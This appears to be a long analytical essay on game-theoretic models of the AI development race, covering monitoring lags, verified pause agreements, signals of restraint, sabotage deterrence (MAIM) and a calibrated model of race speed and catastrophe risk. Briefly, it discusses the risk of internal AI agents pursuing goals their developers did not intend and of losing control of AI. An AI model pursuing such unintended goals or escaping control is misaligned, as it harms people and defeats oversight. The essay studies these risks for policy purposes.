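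| Average time to detect a stop | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Seven months to 2.3 years | Only race until disaster |
| Less than seven months | Racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium, because stopping first pays |

Cutting the average delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only safe outcome, and cutting it further to six months would rule out the worst one. Anyone who uses this model to recommend better monitoring needs to show that the monitoring will be fast enough, not just faster than before.

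The pacing model does not have this problem, because it assumes that both firms are known to be rational and that a firm that slows down can speed up again. The assumption about restarting is more realistic for a pause in training. But real firms may doubt a rival's judgement, so the model probably makes transparency look safer than it is.

### What rivals and regulators can see today

To show that companies' internal systems differ from the ones they sell, Fudenberg and Koh cite a report that METR published in May 2026. It assesses the risk that AI agents used inside the companies that develop them are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The pacing model leaves out this risk because it assumes that a capability does no harm until the firm releases it. If hidden systems are dangerous, a firm that secretly races faces the danger sooner, which makes cheating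 less attractive. But its rival then faces a danger it cannot see or respond to.

To estimate L, a modeller needs the time between a model's first use inside a company and its release. Epoch AI measures a different lag, between the released models of leading developers and those of their imitators. That lag could stay at a few months even if companies held their best systems back for a year.

Current rules do little to shorten L. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state learns something before release but rivals do not. The White House accord of September 2026 asks each company to have an external auditor but, as Gan points out, does not require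 the company to publish the results.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on each company finding out whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace. An audit would therefore help sustain pacing only if the auditor told the other companies, or a body they all trust, the result. An audit that stays private may still make a company safer.

### Giving the technology away

A developer can go further and publish the technology itself. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected openness about safety techniques and goals to help, but he feared that openness about code and science would narrow the gap between rivals just before advanced AI arrived, so that any developer that slowed down for safety would lose the race.

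Gan's conclusion is much more favourable when every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because this removes both the contest and the externality. All N labs then share the same arrival date and hazard, and one lab's extra research has 1/N of its usual effect on each. Each lab therefore weighs the full hazard of faster progress against the full benefit, as the labs would if they decided together.

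In Gan's baseline, three racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research. If speed no longer affected who won the prize but the labs still worked separately, they would devote 0.33 percent. With immediate publication, the figure falls to 0.06 percent, the same as if the labs decided jointly.

Gan presents this as an ideal and lists what would undermine it. A lab that publishes late gets a head start. In the baseline, a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent. A lab could also do some research privately, which publication alone does not prevent. Published findings would reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with them, because the only danger it includes is developers losing control of their systems.

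Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly because they assume different things about the end of the race. In the race models, sharing narrows the gap between the racers, which makes them less careful, and reduces what the winner can keep from the loser, which lowers enmity e. Bostrom worries about sharing that narrows the gap but still leaves a prize for the winner. In Gan's ideal case, sharing continues to the end and nobody can win by being faster.

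In the earlier race, with m = 10 and e = 1, a known lead of 0.3 gives a disaster risk of 71 percent, and a tie gives 80 percent. Sharing that only closes the gap therefore makes the race more dangerous. The risk in a tie is 1 − 0.2/e, so sharing makes this race safer only if it also lowers e below about 0.69. A company that publishes its early work but plans to keep its final system secret helps its rivals catch up without reducing their reasons to race.

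Theft and copying have the same two effects, but without the leader's consent. Soviet spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly, and ChinaTalk's estimate implies that following American models closely cuts the Chinese lag in half. If copying stopped and the lag grew from 7 to 14 months, e in the earlier formula for enmity would rise from 0.11 to 0.21, at a discount rate of 20 percent a year. Better security therefore gives the leader more time to be careful but also makes being first more valuable. Which effect matters more depends on whether the leader would spend the extra time on safety.

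### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also share selectively. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it for weapons.

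The leader could offer money instead, but it might stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to compete. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race, and the leader knows the laggard will do so if the sharing stops. The pact can therefore hold without an outside authority to enforce it, and neither side has to monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards for coming first are high, a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning, so it would want more than the leader is willing to share. If it is very far behind, its threat to resume racing is empty and the leader has little reason to keep sharing.

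For AI, the hardest condition to meet may be that the leader can share something useful without also helping with the dangerous technology. A nuclear power can supply medical isotopes without a bomb design, but a better method for training AI models could speed up both medical research and the race to superintelligence. The leader could more easily separate the two by giving access to a finished system through a service it controls. But the leader could switch the service off, and the laggard would learn little that helped it race, so the laggard's threat to resume racing would weaken.

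### Which secrecy each result varies

The table sorts these results by the three meanings of secrecy from the first section: not knowing a rival's capability, learning of its moves late, and lacking access to its technology.

| | What a racer can hide | Effect of hiding less |
|---|---|---|
| Slantchev | Capability | Better terms in a bargain, but a better-prepared enemy |
| Baliga and Sjöström | Capability | Fewer mistakes, but more reason to build the weapon |
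| Meirowitz and Sartori | Capability, through secret investment | Less uncertainty, and so less risk of war |
| Monteiro and Debs | Moves | Deterrence works and peace holds |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing model | Moves | Pacing is easier to sustain, or no harder |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping model | Moves | A shorter race, but possibly a longer one if trust is low |
| Gan | Technology | Labs slow to the pace they would choose together |
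| *The IAEA Solution* | Technology | The laggard gives up the dangerous technology, if the gap is right |

A model should therefore represent openness with three separate variables: an information condition for capability, a lag L for moves, and a copying time for technology. With a single variable, admitting an evaluator and publishing source code would have the same effect.

Companies' behaviour could show which variable matters most in practice. If companies slowed down after letting in evaluators who reported to their rivals, while still keeping their code secret, the main obstacle to slowing down was probably that they had been learning of each other's moves late. If a leader published its methods and its rivals then cut their safety testing, sharing had probably narrowed the gap between them without reducing the prize for finishing first.

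## Adding ways out of the race: verified agreements, signals of restraint and threats

An evaluator who reports to a rival makes cheating visible, but the report is useless if it arrives too late to act on. An agreement to pause therefore holds only if

time to detect cheating + time to respond < time the cheat needs to gain a decisive lead.

A modeller can also let a country promise not to abuse a win, or let it threaten to disable a rival's attempt to win. Each option changes a different payoff, so each works under different conditions.

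### A pact measured in months

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the timing condition to two countries that pause capability research but continue safety research. The laggard is six months behind. If it secretly resumes capability research while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The laggard takes longer than six months to catch up because it makes most of its progress by copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Eventually it has only its own slow research to rely on. In a simplified version of the model with constant research speeds, copying supplies about 80 percent of the laggard's progress.

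Suppose inspectors need five months to find a secret programme and the leader needs two months to restart. At the start of the pause, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader restarts while it is still ahead. But in Gan's example computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a secret programme launched later moves faster. A year into the pause the laggard needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years it needs 5.7. The leader, which still takes seven months to respond, would then restart more than a month too late, although the gap in capability has not changed. A pact that also stopped the growth of computing power would keep the catch-up time constant.

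### How much monitoring is enough

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it races alone without being caught in time, and 0.6 if its rival does so. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, with probability P, the other country resumes racing and both get 1. Cheating on a compliant rival then has an expected payoff of P + 3.2(1 − P), which is less than the 2.5 from pausing when P is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

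At P = 45 percent, the payoffs before the cost of monitoring are as follows.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2.50, 2.50 | 0.78, 2.21 |
| Cheat | 2.21, 0.78 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it is still an equilibrium for both countries to cheat. Each country should therefore comply only if it thinks its rival is more than 43 percent likely to comply.

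Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pact. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep P at 32 percent, which raises the cost of monitoring. The table assumes that the leader can restart immediately.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
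| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The pact stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when its value falls below 1, the value of racing. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pact to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the pact from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart, the pact lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, a mutual pause becomes safer and the pact lasts until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed pause between the United States and China, would last five years.

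Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time for a pact. A laggard that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pact could start at the baseline cost.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the direction of these effects matters more than the dates. Many governments would also be uneasy with this level of deterrence, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By the same formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the pact.

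The result also depends on what counts as a decisive lead. Gan assumes the leader loses its position once the laggard overtakes it. But in the same scenario, the leader still reaches the most advanced system first even if the laggard cheats from the start and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, because the leader's research is much faster. If only finishing first mattered, the pact would not need to deter this kind of cheating.

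The leader must also be willing to restart the race if it catches a rival cheating. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with those of his main scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting. Safety research makes the threat to restart credible after 6.1 months, and the pact can hold only from then until month 10.4.

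### What inspectors can check

Under Plan A, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited facilities. Hardware is probably the easiest of these to check, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But much of the groundwork remains. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments start tracking AI hardware, invest in chip monitoring and share the locations of major data centres with each other.

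Training runs are harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could identify and classify the data. But nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability.

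Showing that no secret data centres exist is harder still. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival might need to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule them out. They describe the technology for verifying what known systems can do as relatively new. Chips with built-in limits on their use might take several more years to develop.

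A modeller should use separate detection probabilities for hidden chips, forbidden training runs and better algorithms. A single probability could obscure how little inspectors know about algorithms when they can count chips accurately.

### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The agreements that the United States and China have announced so far include none of these inspections. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

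Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments with its ability to break into computer systems. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the two presidents agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue. In September they added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In November, Bessent said the two sides were setting up the channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

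Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

An incident channel could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, though it would not reveal a secret programme. Closer estimates matter because a state that doubts the danger can keep a worried one racing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

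### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest consider a different way out, in which the United States convinces its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The immediate aim is to prevent a rival from starting a war out of fear.

In one game-theoretic model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival. For illustration, suppose war gives each side a payoff of −3 and peace gives each side 0. Domination gives the rival −10, an aggressive United States 8, and a restrained United States 0. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 3/10.

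| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Does it make domination less attractive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow published rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | No |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Yes |
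| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early war. It would accept a cost of up to 11 to avoid losing 3 now and to gain 8 later, while a restrained state would accept only up to 3. Any cost high enough to stop an aggressive state from sending the signal would therefore also stop a restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

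Tied hands can work if breaking the promise lowers the state's payoff by at least 8. Both kinds of state would then make the promise, so the rival learns nothing about the state's intentions from it. The rival still believes the promise because the state would not gain by breaking it. For the rival to learn which kind of state is sending the signal, an aggressive state would have to prefer immediate war to leaving its advantage unused.

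The main difficulty is making the penalty for breaking a promise large enough. A country that dominated the world might care little about its reputation, and its voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But a country with superintelligence might have little need for chips that seem valuable today, and it might also be able to take them back.

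A restrained government may also be replaced by an aggressive one. Patell and Guest calculate that a rival will attack despite a signal if it thinks the chance of this is higher than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination, which is 30 percent here. They apply this to tied hands as well, but a penalty of at least 8 would also deter the aggressive successor, unless it expected to gain more than 8.

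Signals of restraint don't have to reassure a rival as much when it is unsure of the danger. Suppose the rival sees an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The overall chance of domination is 38 percent, which is above the rival's threshold for attacking, so it attacks. If signals cut the 60 percent to 45 percent, the overall chance would fall to 29 percent, just below the threshold. Several weak measures might together achieve this, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow and giving Congress more control over first strikes.

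Credible promises could also make a race safer, because a racer that does not fear domination has a lower enmity e.

### Threatening to disable a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), instead of reassurance. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals have reason to do so whether or not that state would keep control of its system (AI Safety Newsletter, *Superintelligence Strategy*).

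In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state expected 0.70 if both paused, 0.90 from racing alone and 0.36 if only its rival raced. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability q, returns both states to the pause and costs the racer k in lost work. Racing alone no longer pays when

q > 0.20/(0.20 + k).

The threat deters if q is above 67 percent when k = 0.1, or above 40 percent when k = 0.3. The state making the threat must also be willing to carry it out. Successful sabotage raises that state's payoff from 0.36 to 0.70, so an attempt with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the expected loss from retaliation is below 0.17.

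If k is zero, the threat deters nobody unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Iskander Rehman and colleagues make a similar objection, quoted in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). A state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat helps even if the state goes ahead, because protecting the project takes resources away from research, and that a determined rival would face increasingly severe measures. Both replies amount to a higher k in the formula.

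Critics also doubt that states could see enough of each other's work. A state might strike too early because of poor intelligence, or a sudden breakthrough might surprise it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that every race to superintelligence has this problem, and that they propose transparency and verification to reduce it. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it means that a stable version of MAIM needs much the same inspections as a pact.

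Another dispute concerns what would trigger sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line for AI that a state would cross if it had a huge fleet of AI systems develop the next generation without human involvement. They add that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory could automate its research gradually and in private.

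The red line must also leave time to act. David Abecassis argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a timeline of months or years, and that verification could support earlier red lines if those projections are wrong.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation and notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a ladder of responses, starting with milder measures. They also expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they recognise the threat from a superintelligence project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that progress in hardware and algorithms will probably make any such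 deterrence temporary, and that escalation could eventually follow if the states still threaten each other. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

Whether MAIM reduces the risk of war depends on what states would do without it. If they would attack a superintelligence project anyway, agreed rules for sabotage could make war less likely, but if they would otherwise leave it alone, the threats add a danger. Patell and Guest note that experts differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is, and that Hendrycks and colleagues are among those who think it most likely.

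### Attacking on incomplete evidence

A state that fears a rival's project can also wait for better information. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's 2016 article *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* models this choice for nuclear weapons. One state can invest in a bomb, and the other sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly.

A simplified example, not taken from their article, shows why the quality of intelligence matters. As before, war costs the watching state 3 and domination costs it 10. It can attack now or wait a month. During that month, the rival finishes with probability p, and new evidence clears the rival with probability v. If neither happens, the state attacks at the end of the month. Waiting is better when

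3v > 7p.

If v is 20 percent, the state should wait as long as p is below 8.6 percent. If v is 5 percent, it should attack once p is above 2.1 percent. Secrecy can therefore lead the state to attack even when its rival is unlikely to finish soon, because the state would learn little by waiting.

### Making defeat survivable

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

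In the signalling example, halving the loss from being dominated from 10 to 5 would raise the threshold for a preventive attack from 30 to 60 percent. Resilience would also lower enmity e, so the country would have less reason to cut corners in a race. It can build resilience without a rival's consent or inspections.

The strategy's main weakness is that better defences against a rival's weapons may not help with the shared hazard of someone losing control of a superintelligence. The strategy also does not try to slow AI development. It could conflict with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but a resilient AI industry might need some of that protection.

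### What inspection gives away

Secrecy weakens pacts because violations take longer to detect, and it weakens threats because a state may not know when a rival has crossed a red line. It also makes promises of restraint harder to believe, because a rival cannot rule out a hidden system. But the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security, and Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that this is why arms control is rare. Inspectors could learn enough about a model to help a rival copy it, or enough about a data centre to help a rival disable it.

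Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this exposure. Suppose that what inspectors learned at the start of a pause cut the laggard's catch-up time from 12 months to six. Inspection would help detect cheating but also make it quicker, so enough monitoring to deter it would cost 1.72. That is more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the pact, so neither would sign.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what inspectors see. A chip count reveals little about how to build a better AI model, whereas access to training methods could reveal a great deal. Data-centre locations are useful to both inspectors and attackers, though rivals may already know where the largest sites are. If governments accept chip counts but refuse access to training runs even when inspections are cheap, fear of exposure is probably the main obstacle. An arms-race model that includes only the cost of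 inspections will then overstate how long a pact can last.

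## Putting numbers in: what a calibrated model says about speed and risk

The pact in the previous section expired at month 18.9, a date that depended on illustrative payoffs. To get more meaningful dates, a modeller has to calibrate the model by choosing numbers that make it reproduce a target such as a measured trend or an expert's estimate. Gan does this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a preprint dated November 2026.

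In the baseline, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI along the way. If a common rule set every lab's speed, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 6 percent. The baseline figures are assumptions, and the other two follow from them and several further assumptions.

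### From computing power to catastrophe

Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, and the lab divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles its speed. Better AI also makes the research ten times faster over the whole period. As a result, a lab at full speed takes 15 of its 18 months to get halfway up the capability scale.

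If a lab always gives a share x of its computing to capability research, the period lasts

12 × log₂[1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)] months.

Cutting x from 50 to 25 percent adds only four months to the period, because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage. The labs have to cut x to 0.06 percent to extend the period to 69 months.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. If a lab uses the usual 5 percent of its computing for safety research, a year of that research reduces later hazards by 64 percent. Each addition of computing helps less than the last, so a lab that quadruples its safety share builds up this knowledge only 1.5 times as fast.

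Bostrom distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of using a system of a given capability, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system with unknown properties, and it depends on how far a lab advances, regardless of how long that takes. Gan assumes that each source accounts for half the danger at full speed, and that three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed lab covers in three months.

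The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to H = 1.39.

### What another month is worth to a lab

Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each advance, but it also adds months of state hazard. In the baseline, when the labs slow down slightly from full speed, each extra month removes 0.108 of cumulative hazard through added knowledge and adds 0.026 through added exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, about 0.083 or 8.3 percent, the value of a month. This value falls as the labs slow down further.

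Suppose all three labs move at the same speed and one considers arriving a month later.

- Only a third of the hazard comes from its own research, so the delay reduces the total by a third of the value of a month.
- Waiting for its payoff costs the lab 0.25 percent, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year.
- The lab also becomes less likely to win a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a month's delay costs it another 2.5 percent of its expected payoff.

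The lab stops slowing down when a third of the value of a month equals 2.75 percent, so the value itself is about 8.3 percent. For N labs with a monthly discount rate r, this hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × the prize's share of industry value,

where κ is 0.075 a month and measures how strongly a head start affects the odds. It does the same job as decisiveness m, but for a lead in months.

Under a common rule, a month of delay needs a much smaller benefit to be worthwhile. The rule reduces the hazard at every lab at once, and no lab falls behind because they all still finish together. The labs therefore keep slowing down until the benefit of another month's delay falls to 0.25 percent, the loss from waiting.

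| | Required value of a month | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| A lottery awards the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months come from the formula above. The other figures are Gan's.)

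The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. The results also depend heavily on the discount rate. If the labs discounted at 9 percent a year, the common rule's hurdle would be 0.75 percent, the same as in the lottery row. Following the rule would then take 55 months and leave a 12 percent chance of catastrophe.

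One country also could not take 69 months, because the rule would not bind its foreign rivals. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, Gan finds that the best research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing labs differ from coordinated ones in two ways. They compete for the prize, and each lab ignores most of the hazard that its speed adds (the hazard externality). How much of the 69-point gap in risk each difference accounts for depends on which one you remove first.

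Awarding the prize by lottery removes the contest and lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first takes full account of the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

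The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard gives every reason to hurry three times the usual weight, so the contest's 2.5 percent adds 7.5 percent to the hurdle. Neither force alone leads to much research, as the middle rows of the table show.

Gan also runs a case in which racing carries a 25 percent risk and the common rule 3.8 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, an average of 44 percent. With less danger to avoid, the benefit of a month's delay at full speed is only 1.7 percent. Discounting and the externality offset 0.75 percentage points of that, so the contest has to offset about 1 point instead of 7.5. This requires a κ of about 0.01, at which a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only 1.12.

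The labs behave identically in the two cases, so we cannot infer from their behaviour how decisive the contest is unless we also know how dangerous they think the technology is. A lab might use half its computing power for research because it badly wants to win, or because its managers underestimate the risk.

### When only one lab holds back

Suppose one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent without waiting for the others. If its two rivals changed nothing, they would produce a hazard of 0.92, two thirds of the original total. The careful lab would add about 0.02, so the risk would be 1 − exp(−0.94), or 61 percent. In the model, the rivals also cut their research shares, from 50 to 35 percent, which brings the risk down to 57 percent. The total reduction in risk is only 27 percent of what it would be if every lab were held to the 0.06 percent share.

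Gan finds that when a lab holds back slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the value each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. His baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two cases. A voluntary pledge by all three labs to slow down would not hold, since each could gain by speeding up again. These results assume that each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it. Labs that could watch each other and respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, would have more reason to keep such a pledge.

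### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI). The accord asks each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, followed by an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

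The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

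In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because it changes nothing in the formula for the hurdle. The same number of labs compete for the same prize, and each can still choose its own research share.

The accord could still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. If it led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would put all their remaining computing into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

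Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old research share, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs would raise that share to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. This is a partial version of the risk compensation described earlier, in which racing completely cancelled the benefit of a safety discovery.

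The conclusion about speed follows largely from the model's assumption that an audit can't affect a lab's research share. In practice an auditor might find a serious fault and persuade the board to delay a training run. Gan's result is therefore a good reply to anyone who expects audits to remove the incentive to race, but it doesn't show that audits would never delay a dangerous system.

### Where the numbers come from

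Four of the targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026. The project says it is "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the figures as an example.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| 18 months at full speed | AI Futures Project |
| 75 percent risk at full speed | AI Futures Project |
| Three labs | AI Futures Project |
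| 40 percent risk with regulation | AI Futures Project, for a different policy from the one Gan models |
| Computing power doubles every six months | Gan's assumption, in line with the past growth of training compute |
| Division of each lab's computing power | Gan's assumption |
| Equal state and step hazard, mostly late | Gan's assumption |
| Prize worth half of industry value | Gan's assumption |
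| Strength of the contest, κ | Fitted so that racing labs choose 50 percent research |

The 40 percent risk estimate determines how useful delay is in the model. The AI Futures Project estimated it for a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan applies it to a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety research and no growth in computing power. To leave a 40 percent risk, the pause has to cut cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51. A year of learning that multiplies the later hazard by 0.36 brings it to 0.49, and exposure during the pause adds 0.02. So the model's value for the productivity of safety research comes from a guess about a regulatory regime, and nobody has measured that productivity directly.

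The results are also sensitive to the fitted value of κ. If κ were half as large, racing labs would devote 8 percent of their computing to research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as large, they would devote 95 percent and the risk would be 81 percent. The number of labs matters about as much. With two labs, the research share is 11 percent and the risk is 53 percent, while with four the figures are 95 percent and 81 percent. Both comparisons hold the other inputs fixed.

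### Where the fit fails

If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes racing labs choose 50 percent research. A shorter takeoff spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so each extra month with a dangerous system adds more danger. For a nine-month takeoff, the added danger rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent a month, while the benefit of extra knowledge barely changes. A lab whose rivals spent 50 percent on research would then do better by almost stopping or by racing at full speed.

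This is a serious limitation, because Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. If he instead keeps κ at its baseline value, then with a nine-month takeoff the labs race at the 95 percent limit and the risk is 77 percent. The race is still dangerous, but the model no longer reproduces the behaviour used to calibrate it. Longer takeoffs are less of a problem. At 36 months the fit works, and the common rule reduces the risk from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

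The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. The value of a month at 50 percent research is proportional to cumulative hazard, so at a 10 percent risk it is 8.3 × 0.105/1.39, or 0.63 percent. That is less than the 0.75 percent hurdle without any contest, so the labs would spend more than half their computing on research even if a lottery awarded the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That is reasonable, but someone who accepts the survey figures for this scenario can't use his model to attribute the race to the contest.

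The fit also fails if the year-long pause leaves a risk above about 49 percent, which would mean that safety research is less productive, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total. Delay is worth less in both cases.

### When delay adds danger

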